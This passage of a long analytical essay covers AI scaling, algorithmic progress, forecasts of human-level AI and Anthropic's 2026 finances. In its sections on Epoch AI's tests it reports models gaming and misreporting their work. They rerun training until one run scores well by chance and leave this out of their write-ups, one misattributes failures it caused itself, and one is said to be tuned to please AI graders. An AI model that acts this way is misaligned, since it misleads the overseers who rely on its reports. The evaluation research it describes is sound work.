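Cahn's remark of October 2025 that progress had "tapered off" was therefore a fair description of pretraining at OpenAI, but not of what the models could do. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their scores on an index of capability as 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored only 137, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly identical losses, and scored 130, 133 and 140. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is substantial, but small gaps mean little because the tests were run under differing conditions.

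In 2026 the mismatch reversed. Loss fell several times faster than before, but measures of capability did not speed up to match. One explanation, given in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research, and more computing power, at once. If so, the steep part of the curve is partly a one-off. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though he notes that OpenAI itself admits the sample was small. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, argues that pretraining still works but points out that the chart plots loss against date, not against the computing power used. For an investor this is the most serious gap, because nobody outside OpenAI can tell from the chart how much of the fall came from more computing power.

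Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, where the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 50%. He adds that he does not know what those capabilities will be (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). A company can therefore plan a training run and predict its loss to within a few hundredths without knowing what new capabilities it will be able to sell.

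### Practice and longer reasoning

Most of o3's advantage over GPT-4o came from reinforcement learning. In this second stage of training, the model attempts tasks such as math problems or programming, often with answers that a computer can check, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that loss does not reflect this stage at all. Kaplan also worked on the 2020 scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer.

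Reinforcement learning also follows regular patterns, but researchers know them less well. In 2025 Devvrit Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 chip-hours on experiments and found that success rates follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then leveling off. They could predict the results of larger runs from smaller ones. The level at which the curve flattened depended on the training method, so a developer can't make up for a poor method by buying more chips.

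Models can also improve by working longer on each question. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. The model's accuracy on a mathematics exam rose by roughly the same amount each time OpenAI multiplied the computing power spent on an answer. A developer pays to train a model once, however many customers it wins, but pays for long reasoning again with every question. If recent progress had come mainly from ever longer reasoning, each new ability would cost more to provide. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that it mostly has not. One reader of the piece suggests checking this by comparing how quickly the cost of running the models doubles with how quickly the length of the tasks they can finish doubles.

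Developers adopted these methods together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. The research group Epoch AI found that progress in capabilities sped up at about the time when reinforcement learning, written-out reasoning and computing power per answer all grew, within a few months of one another. Three of its four measures show the acceleration. On the fourth, which is based on a programming test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, progress continued at its old pace. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that kind of work. If so, the gains from reinforcement learning may be largest on the kinds of tasks developers chose to train for, and an investor can't assume that they will spread to every job a customer might pay for.

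### Better algorithms

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less computing power a developer needs, year by year, to reach the same ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training computing power) + b

where k is what extra computing power adds and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k they compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, since the models in each family share a recipe. This gave k = 0.168. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing power needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, every year.

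We can also use these values to calculate how much capability extra computing power adds, which we could not do with the loss formula. Ten times the computing power adds 0.168 × ln 10, or about 0.39 points. Leading models had been gaining 0.55 points a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, so a tenfold increase was equivalent to about eight months of progress. Better methods alone accounted for 0.3 of the 0.55 points.

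The evidence for all this is limited. The annual saving ranges from nothing to a factor of 50, depending on the Llama family. The method also counts gains from reinforcement learning as algorithmic, even when a developer spent heavily to get them.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, got a much lower estimate by experiment. They trained small models with each year's published methods and each year's public collections of text, from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 44 times in six years, or not quite double each year. The tests covered only pretraining, public methods and tiny models, so the results probably understate what leading developers achieved. Patel and Han think the main value of the new designs was to make very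 large training runs possible.

Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many innovations help little in small training runs and more in larger ones. In an example with invented numbers, a design that uses only part of the model for each token saves about 10% in a small run and makes a large one four times as efficient. Ho and colleagues had to assume in their estimate that no such effect exists. If the effect is strong, some of the apparent progress in algorithms would have been worth little without bigger data centres, and that progress would slow if data centres stopped growing.

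Algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, Kaplan of Anthropic writes in a post of 4 December 2026. He adds that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) thinks the largest Claude models probably used more, which is consistent with Kaplan's claim about most of the models.

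An Nvidia H100 chip performs at most about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost about $210 million at an assumed rent of $3 an hour. Casado estimated the cost of training a leading model at $3 billion to $5 billion. Both figures could be right if he had larger models in mind, or if most of the money is spent on work before the final run.

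OpenAI's spending is evidence for the second possibility. In 2025, Epoch AI's researchers estimated that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and training. By their estimate, the final training runs of released models took only a minority of that $5 billion, and most of the rest paid for experiments. This helps explain the other half of Kaplan's statement, that computing power is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Better algorithms come from trying many ideas, most of which fail, and each trial takes computing power.

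### Who gains when progress gets cheaper

Efficiency gains help a model developer, but they also help its rivals catch up. If Ho and colleagues' central estimate holds, a rival could reproduce a $210 million training run for about $35 million a year later, and for about $6 million a year after that. An investor who pays for a lead would therefore see it shrink quickly. The rival has to know the methods, though, and developers keep many of them secret. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish, now also at Anthropic, believes the company trains more efficiently than its competitors. He can't see their figures, but if he is right, methods have spread more slowly than this calculation implies. The leader can also use each saving to train a better model, so that the rival catches up only with last year's product. Whether customers will pay extra for the newer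 one depends on price competition.

If a task comes to need a sixth of the computing power, data-centre owners need customers to buy six times as many tasks to keep the same machines busy. If customers buy ten times as many, demand for computing power rises by two-thirds. Savings in training do not translate directly into savings in use, but the two are linked. Chinchilla was better than Gopher and, because it was smaller, also cheaper to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how developers now go further and train small models on far more text than the 2022 rule recommends, accepting less efficient training in return for a model that is cheap to run.

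If models become cheaper to improve, data centres could therefore fill up while developers lose their lead, or chips could sit idle while a developer with valuable secret methods prospers. An investor who owns shares in both data centres and developers is partly hedged, unlike a lender to a single data centre.

The middle reading links better models to higher spending. The 2020 account of that link, that a larger training run yields a better model, is out of date, but spending on experiments can maintain the link. McCandlish also expects AI to take over more of the research on algorithms, which could speed up progress without much larger training runs. Models would then keep improving even if spending levelled off, which would be better for investors in AI developers than for investors in chip makers.

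### Power, chips and data

A training run of 10^26 operations is far from any physical limit. Over 100 days, it would use about 29,000 H100 chips and draw roughly 40 megawatts, while the largest data centres now draw a gigawatt or more. The strain on the power supply comes from the combined load of experiments, reinforcement learning and answering customers' questions.

In August 2024 Jaime Sevilla and colleagues estimated that the largest training run feasible by 2030 would use about 2 × 10^29 operations. Power was the tightest constraint, followed by the supply of chips, which was limited by advanced packaging and the fast memory that sits beside the processor. The estimate predates most of today's building plans, so a run that size may be feasible sooner. It would be 2,000 times as large as a run of 10^26 operations. By the 2022 formula, that increase would remove about 70% of the remaining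 reducible error. On Ho and colleagues' scale it would add about 1.3 points, a little over twice the gain from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, before any gain from better methods. At the rent assumed above, the run would cost $420 billion. Chips will be cheaper per operation by 2030, but money could well still be a tighter limit than power.

Training text may run short first. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the public internet holds about 300 trillion usable tokens written by people, and that developers would use them up between 2026 and 2032. In one projection by Hoffmann and colleagues, a model that balances size against training text would need 292 trillion tokens at a budget of 1.75 × 10^28 operations. That budget is less than a tenth of the largest training run that Sevilla and colleagues thought feasible. Models trained on extra text would use up the supply sooner.

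Developers can reuse text, add images and video, or have models write new training material, known as synthetic data. Patel and Han report that training on the same text many times gives worse results than training on a larger, less carefully chosen collection. They did not test synthetic data and have no particular reason to think it will fail, but if its benefits prove limited, they expect the main source of progress in pretraining to stall. Reinforcement learning depends less on human writing because the model produces its own attempts, though someone still has to supply tasks and a reliable way to grade the attempts.

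## Whether better models are reaching human-level intelligence

Even if developers find enough power, chips and text, their models could improve every year without ever reaching human level, as several prominent critics expect. So far these critics have been right that bigger training runs alone would not be enough, but mostly wrong about the pace of progress.

### Why critics doubt that scaling will get there

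In March 2022, before ChatGPT existed, Gary Marcus argued in "Deep learning is hitting a wall" that scaling had made models better at predicting words, which is not the same as comprehension. He also warned that scaling laws are only observations and might stop holding, as Moore's law for computer chips arguably had. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) said he had been proved right. By his estimate, investors had put about half a trillion dollars into the premise that more data and chips would produce AGI. Yet xAI's Grok 3, built with 15 times the computing power of its predecessor, still described to him, as certain fact, an earthquake in Montana that had never happened.

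Developers were by then turning to models that reason at length before answering. Marcus expected this to help for a while on some problems. But he noticed that every developer was demonstrating the approach on mathematics and programming, where a computer can produce verified training examples in bulk. He doubted that it would work as well where no such examples exist.

In *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI*, written for the Institute for New Economic Thinking three years after ChatGPT's release, the economist Servaas Storm argues that language models complete text by matching patterns and lack a proper world model. A world model is an internal picture of how things work that would let them cope with unfamiliar situations. Storm concludes that without one they will keep making things up, and that they "still can't reason reliably and never will". He cites three tests by the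 computer scientist Niloofar Mireshghallah. Leading models were improving quickly on mathematics, but their gains on programming had begun to slow, and they were improving only slowly on a task about privacy and what other people know. Storm also expects model collapse, in which models trained on AI-written text pass on their errors and get worse with each generation.

David Bader's comparison with ladders to the moon holds only if AGI needs a fundamentally different approach. In that case, he told Milmo, enlarging transformers, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, is wasted effort. He doesn't show that AGI needs a different approach. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the right approach is for AI to learn a world model from physical data instead of only language, according to Landymore. The critics have not always agreed with each other, and in 2022 LeCun was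 among those who ridiculed Marcus's article.

Many researchers shared these doubts in early 2025. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) published a survey asking how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, and 76% of respondents answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". Van der Weij notes that 67% of the 475 respondents came from universities and 19% from companies. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, makes the result sound narrower than it was, because the question covered every current approach to AI. The association's panel of 24 researchers also said that the systems planned poorly over long periods, could not keep learning after training, had no structured memory of past events, and were weak at reasoning about cause and effect.

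The survey is good evidence that few academics believed in pure scaling, but weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive. Somebody who expected one new idea to produce AGI by 2030 could still have answered "very unlikely". "Current" in the survey also meant the methods of 2024 and early 2025, when developers had just begun to train models to reason and most university researchers could not see what the companies were trying in private.

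### Why others expect progress to continue

Yoshua Bengio judged a stall unlikely without calculating the odds, but there are good reasons for his view. Developers have several ways to improve a model, and when gains from pretraining slowed at OpenAI, further gains came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Progress would stall only if all of these methods stopped working at once, along with any new ones that researchers found in the meantime.

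AI has also begun to speed up AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's November 2026 investigation of this effect at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to research and found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

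Anthropic has a formal threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Roughly, progress must be twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause. The company said in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says she thinks the company has already met it. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation. She writes that if each acceleration feeds the next, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

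That extrapolation depends on how much of the research AI can take over. Suppose AI does a share f of the research instantly, while people do the rest at their old speed. Research then goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast. AI can double the pace by taking over half the work, but it must take over 90% to make research ten times as fast and 99% to make it a hundred times as fast. The speedup therefore depends heavily on the last few tasks, which may be the hardest to hand over. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explained in its *Technical primer*, published on 30 November, that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. METR's finding that nothing has blocked the acceleration so far is encouraging for those who expect it to continue, but it covers only the tasks AI had already taken over.

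### How the forecasts turned out

Three kinds of result are useful for judging earlier forecasts: a broad index of test scores, a puzzle test designed to be easy for people and hard for AI, and a famous mathematics problem.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years. By late October, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared the lead at 169 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November, roughly two months after Astra's launch. At the earlier pace, that five-point gain would have taken about four months. These scores do not look like a plateau, but one jump is weak evidence that progress is speeding up. Epoch AI originally gave Astra 166 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks,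 but not on software engineering*) and later raised it by three points, more than half the size of the jump.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that the player must work out by exploring. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve all of it, but the leading models scored under 1%. In September, OpenAI announced a score of 99.9% in *GPT-6 Astra*. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, which the foundation confirmed in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

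Both results came from a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. According to MindStudio, a software company, this setup preserves the model's reasoning from one step to the next. Customers arguably use these models this way anyway, but the adaptation makes comparisons with older scores unfair. On the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 did better, with 79%. Even without the adaptation, the models went from solving almost none of the test to solving most of it in eight months.

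On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. Mathematicians had been trying to prove this conjecture about prime numbers since 1859. Alpöge guided the approach. The proof is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

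The table scores six forecasts against this record. Two of them come from Marcus's article. Elon Musk predicted in 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. In November 2024, the investor Marc Andreessen said that models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities". *AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027.

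| Forecast | Result by December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Marcus, March 2022: deep learning is hitting a wall | Wrong about capability, but right so far that larger training runs alone would not produce AGI |
| Musk, 2024: AI smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025 | Wrong. Three months after the deadline, models scored under 1% on puzzles that people could solve |
| Andreessen, November 2024: models are hitting a ceiling | Wrong |
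| Storm, late 2025: scaling has hit a wall, and models will never reason reliably | Wrong about the wall, and wrong about reasoning at least in mathematics |
| Bengio, January 2026: continued progress is likelier than a stall | Right so far |
| *AI 2027*: AI takes over AI research in 2027 | Undecided. Mowshowitz considers METR's measured acceleration several months ahead of the scenario |

People have repeatedly claimed that AI progress has stalled, usually after a disappointing release. Landymore recalls that OpenAI's GPT-5 revived this claim in the summer of 2025, and that Google's Gemini 3 restored some confidence that November. Forecasters who expected human-level AI by a particular date have been no more accurate, at least where the date has passed. Marcus also predicted "a major correction, possibly soon" in the market. AI shares fell sharply 21 months later, in November 2026. But models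 were then improving faster than ever, so the fall does little to support the reason he gave.

Storm could fairly reply that Lean, not Claude, made the Riemann proof reliable, since a model can produce any number of wrong steps if a program rejects them. But finding the right steps is hard to describe as mere autocompletion. His prediction of model collapse has also failed so far, perhaps because developers select and grade the AI-written material they train on, while the collapse he describes comes from training on it indiscriminately.

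### Tests on real work

Epoch AI tested whether models could do its staff's jobs. Mantell and Stewart report that researchers gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: designing graphics, writing short research reports, building interactive data tools, investigating data centres and planning research. Each model received roughly what a new employee would, including a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no help from people.

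The researchers then graded the work against the same list of requirements they would apply to a colleague's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would still have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision, and the unmet 35% may include the hardest requirements, so the score does not mean that AI could do 65% of the job.

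In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set the length limit for their answers too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, when its own limit had caused them. A competent programmer could have written the code for that experiment and still missed the problem, because spotting it required asking whether the result made sense.

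Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models took the test in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models matched an outside contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings, and they preferred their own work to better work by people.

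GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more. The two are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so anyone who used the index to choose between them for this work would have missed a large difference. If the October and November rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best score rose by 17 points in just over a month, while OpenAI's did not rise.

The test covered only 11 tasks at one small research organisation, Epoch AI, but its staff could judge the work as an employer would, which is rare in AI testing. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on its first try, so Hong and colleagues dropped that task from the test, and Epoch AI now partly automates it.

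Other tests of professional work give very different scores. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) report in *GDPx* that the best model scored 12% on their benchmark, which covers 11 fields where they expect AI to be most valuable, including chip design, finance and law. The benchmark has 206 tasks, made with 14 specialised data companies (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*). On Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 75.5% on tasks from investment banking, corporate law and consulting that would take a professional several hours. The scores differ largely because of how hard the makers chose to make the tasks, and neither score estimates the share of professional work that AI can do.

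### Can a model invent a new method?

Research on AI itself matters most to people who expect rapid progress, and Epoch AI has tested models on it too. In an experiment called InnovationEval, it asked a model to invent a new way of improving another model after pretraining and to beat a strong existing method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) compared the results with SDPO, a technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. SDPO was published too recently for the two models in the main test, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to have seen it. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

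Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it also slowed training considerably. When Owen and Bye adjusted for the extra time, the figure fell to 15%. Even that smaller gain seems to have come from copying older methods that the model had access to.

Both models exaggerated what they had done. They repeated almost identical training runs until one happened to score well, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention the repeats in its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing. A research manager would therefore have to check everything, which would use up some of the time the AI was supposed to save.

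Owen and Bye repeated the test with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which had probably read about SDPO in training. Both did better, as expected, but still fell short of the original result. Astra partly rebuilt SDPO without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up after several failed experiments, which suggests that having good ideas is only part of the difficulty.

An important weakness of the experiment is that it compares the models with a human idea already known to have worked, when most research ideas fail. A team of people with the same 3,000 hours and no hint might well have failed too, and one technique is a small sample. The result is also compatible with METR's finding that AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, because people there choose the projects and catch the mistakes, whereas InnovationEval left the models to do everything.

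### Why checkable answers make such a difference

Models that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis but cannot plan a modest experiment are less strange than they seem. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of finding a proof in one attempt. If it makes 500 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99.3%.

Lean can automatically discard failed proofs, so even a model whose attempts are nearly always wrong can, in practice, nearly always deliver a correct proof. The developer has to pay for 500 attempts instead of one, but that is a small cost for proving a famous theorem.

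A research plan has no such checker. Suppose an expert reads 500 plans, of which five are good, and mistakenly approves 5% of the bad ones. She will approve about 25 bad plans along with the five good ones, so five out of six approved plans will be bad. Generating more plans would not change that proportion. The models in InnovationEval exploited this weakness when they repeated their training runs, because a useless method occasionally gets a good score by chance when scores are noisy.

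The problem also affects training. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever the grader rewards, and developers often use another AI as the grader when no exact check exists. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing answers that an AI grader will score highly, which may not be what the user wanted. In his experience, it solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty telling what the user is asking for.

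This part of Marcus's argument has held up best. But the line between the two kinds of work is not fixed. A company can break a vague job into parts and write tests for some of them, and Fable 5.2's higher score on Epoch AI's tasks suggests that models are improving at open-ended work too. A clear score also doesn't guarantee success. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling at the basic difficulty of the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of games. At the hardest difficulty, the best model won 20%, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players.

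People who expect rapid progress also argue that much AI research is checkable, so AI might discover better ways to teach judgement even if it starts with little of its own. This is possible, but InnovationEval tested this kind of research, and the models did badly.

### What counts as human level, and what nobody has shown

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in September that AGI is here, according to Latent Space. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI or "jagged AGI", meaning it is brilliant at some things and poor at others. They may disagree with the sceptics more about what to call the models than about what the models can do.

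If human level means matching people on a demanding test of reasoning, AI has reached it several times. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation said that GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of ARC-AGI-3's levels, which amounts to parity on that test. If it means replacing accountants and lawyers, as in Milmo's definition, a model that fails a quarter of Mercor's tasks can assist them well but cannot yet replace them. AI is even further from meeting the definition given by OpenAI's finance chief, that it can take on most of the world's valuable work. If AGI must do nearly all intellectual work about as well as people do, it had not arrived by December 2026, because the best public models could not meet an ordinary employer's standard on any of the tasks Epoch AI set them.

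Nobody has proved that larger models, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning will eventually close that gap, or that they can't. To justify "never", Storm would have to show that no amount of prediction and practice can produce a working picture of the world, but he cites only the failings of particular models, some of which later models have overcome. Cotra's extrapolation depends on AI becoming good at choosing research questions and judging the answers. The present rate of progress is evidence that this may happen, but AI has not yet done it without people.

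It is also unclear how quickly gains on checkable tasks will carry over to the rest of intellectual work. They could carry over within a year or two, or the last part of many jobs could remain too hard for models for decades. An investor who is counting on human-level AI needs the gains to carry over quickly, before the loans fall due.

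## Whether AI can earn enough without human-level intelligence

Without human-level AI, investors' returns have to come from sales of less capable models. Those sales already total tens of billions of dollars a year. Anthropic's sales nearly cover its costs, including research, according to its published accounts. But most of the money seems to come from a small group of customers, who pay mainly for help with programming.

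### Sales so far

Anthropic's annual revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (IANS, 2026). The company added its third-quarter results to the prospectus on 2 November 2026, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) compares them with earlier results. The table's first-quarter figures are the first-half figures minus the second-quarter figures.

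| 2026 | Revenue | Added since the previous quarter | Operating result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | about $2.7 billion | loss of $1.67 billion |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $6.8 billion | profit of $0.97 billion |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $5.4 billion | loss of $0.57 billion |

*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's sales growth fell from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. No company can more than double its sales every quarter for long, but SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) reports that the amount of revenue Anthropic added also shrank, by about a fifth. Anthropic says that price cuts and discounts cost it about $600 million. It would have needed about $1.4 billion more revenue to match the second quarter's gain, so lower prices explain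 roughly 40% of the shortfall.

Damodaran (2026), in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, blames the slowdown on OpenAI's gains, a shortage of computing capacity and customers moving to cheaper open models. The shortage would be the least worrying cause, because it would mean Anthropic had buyers it could not serve. Mowshowitz thinks growth probably picked up again in the fourth quarter, but early data from Ramp, which handles cards and bills for more than 85,000 American businesses, suggest otherwise. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that Ramp's customers spent only 0.5% more on Anthropic's tokens in October than in September. Those customers lean towards start-ups, though, and large corporations may have behaved differently.

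OpenAI has disclosed less. It filed its prospectus confidentially, according to PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026). In January 2026 its finance chief said its run-rate revenue for 2025 was more than $20 billion, but that figure is now old. OpenAI sells mostly to consumers, whereas Anthropic gets about 85% of its revenue from businesses, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*. In October, 40.6% of Ramp's customers paid OpenAI and 44.8% paid Anthropic.

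The hyperscalers' AI revenue is even harder to measure. Microsoft said in January 2025 that its AI business had passed $13 billion a year, but such a figure can combine what model developers pay to rent computers with what other customers pay for AI assistants.

### How run rates mislead

According to InterCapital, Anthropic's run rate was $1 billion at the end of 2024, but its revenue for the year was $386 million. At the end of 2025 the run rate was $9 billion, and the year's revenue was $4.6 billion. Each run rate was at least about twice the revenue for the year just ended, but far too low as a forecast for the next year. Revenue in 2025 was more than four times the run rate at the start of that year, and Anthropic took in much more than $9 billion in the first six months of 2026.

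Run rates can also hide a slowdown. Anthropic's rose from $47 billion in late May to $65 billion at the end of July, about 18% a month. At that pace, it would have reached about $90 billion by the end of September. But $65 billion a year is about $5.4 billion a month, and SaaStr notes that monthly revenue averaged only $5.65 billion over the third quarter. Sales can therefore have grown by only 3% or 4% a month in August and September, which implies a run rate of about $70 billion. The amended prospectus has a blank for the 31 October figure.

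### What a sale costs

Developers charge business customers mostly by the token. If a developer charges $10 for a million tokens and spends $1.50 on the computing that produces them, it keeps $8.50, a gross margin of 85%. Anthropic had the same margin in the first half of 2026, when it spent $2.4 billion on serving customers who paid it $16.3 billion, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. The headline of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* gives the same percentage.

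Anthropic's high gross margin is recent. Its serving costs rose by 135% in a year while its revenue rose by 1,300%, so a year earlier it must have spent about $1.0 billion on serving to earn less than $1.2 billion in revenue, a gross margin of around 12%.

Kahn also reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development. That figure can't be for computing alone, because the company's total computing and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes in *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). It probably includes researchers' pay. If the $2.4 billion spent on serving customers all went to computing, at most about $6.5 billion was left for research computing.

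On that understanding, the half-year looks like this. The line for other costs is whatever remains once the reported figures are subtracted.

| First half of 2026 | $ billion |
| --- | --- |
| Revenue | 16.3 |
| Serving customers | −2.4 |
| Sales, administration and other costs | −4.9 |
| Profit before research | 9.0 |
| Research and development | −9.7 |
| Operating result | −0.7 |

Before paying for research on new models, Anthropic earned 55 cents on every dollar of sales, which would make it very profitable if that research were optional. After paying for it, the company lost a little. For now, research is closer to unavoidable than optional, because customers can switch to a better model within days. However, Anthropic could have broken even by cutting its research spending by about 7%.

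If every developer stopped making progress at once, none of them would fall behind by spending less on research. But cheaper rivals would catch up, and the leaders could no longer charge extra for being ahead. Had Anthropic sold the same number of tokens at half the price, its profit before research costs would have dropped from $9.0 billion to about $0.9 billion. Lower prices would attract more customers, but a stall could still eliminate most of a developer's profit along with research, its largest cost.

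The amount of computing counted as "serving customers" depends partly on how it is classified. If all computing counted as a cost of sales, Anthropic's gross margin for the first half would be 45%. Before the filing, PitchBook estimated the company's second-quarter gross margin at about 44%.

SiliconANGLE's *The hidden threat in Anthropic’s prospectus* (2026), a guest column, argues that AI may become more expensive per unit as a developer grows. Copying an ordinary program costs almost nothing, but every answer from a model takes computing power. So far, unit costs have mostly fallen. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company's revenue per dollar of computing rose from less than 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026.

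Anthropic's third-quarter results give the column some support. The company had to buy $5.0 billion of computing on short-term contracts, which it says cost significantly more than its multi-year ones, and its adjusted margin fell from 19% to 15%. Anthropic expects to replace these contracts with cheaper long-term capacity. If it does, the higher cost came from Anthropic growing faster than suppliers could build capacity, and the column's more general argument would still lack evidence.

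### Five results for one half-year

Anthropic's reported results for the first half of 2026 range from a loss of $80.7 billion to a profit of $1.6 billion, or $3.9 billion in cash.

| Reported figure | Amount | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Net loss | −$80.7 billion | Everything, including changes in the value of financial instruments |
| Damodaran's operating loss | over −$8 billion | Apparently the net loss without the largest of those changes |
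| Operating loss | −$0.693 billion | Revenue minus operating expenses |
| Adjusted operating income | +$1.62 billion | The same, without share-based pay and non-cash donations |
| Cash from operations | +$3.93 billion | Cash received from the business minus cash paid out |

Reuters' *Anthropic logged net loss of over US$80 billion* (2026) attributes the loss largely to convertible bonds, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. As Anthropic's valuation rose, the shares it owed these investors became more valuable, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss. Franzen's *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (2026) puts the charge for these and other financing instruments at about $72.4 billion. Anthropic did not pay this sum to anyone. Its other shareholders bear the cost because they own a smaller part of the company after the exchange.

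Damodaran describes his figure of more than $8 billion as corrected for non-cash charges, but he probably subtracted only $72 billion of them from the net loss. Franzen found a further $8.72 billion of non-cash charges on other instruments, which accounts for the difference between their figures.

The operating loss of $693 million is the fairest single figure. Adjusted income leaves out share-based pay, which is a real cost because staff would otherwise want cash. Cash flow looked better than the underlying business partly because of when customers paid Anthropic and when it paid its suppliers.

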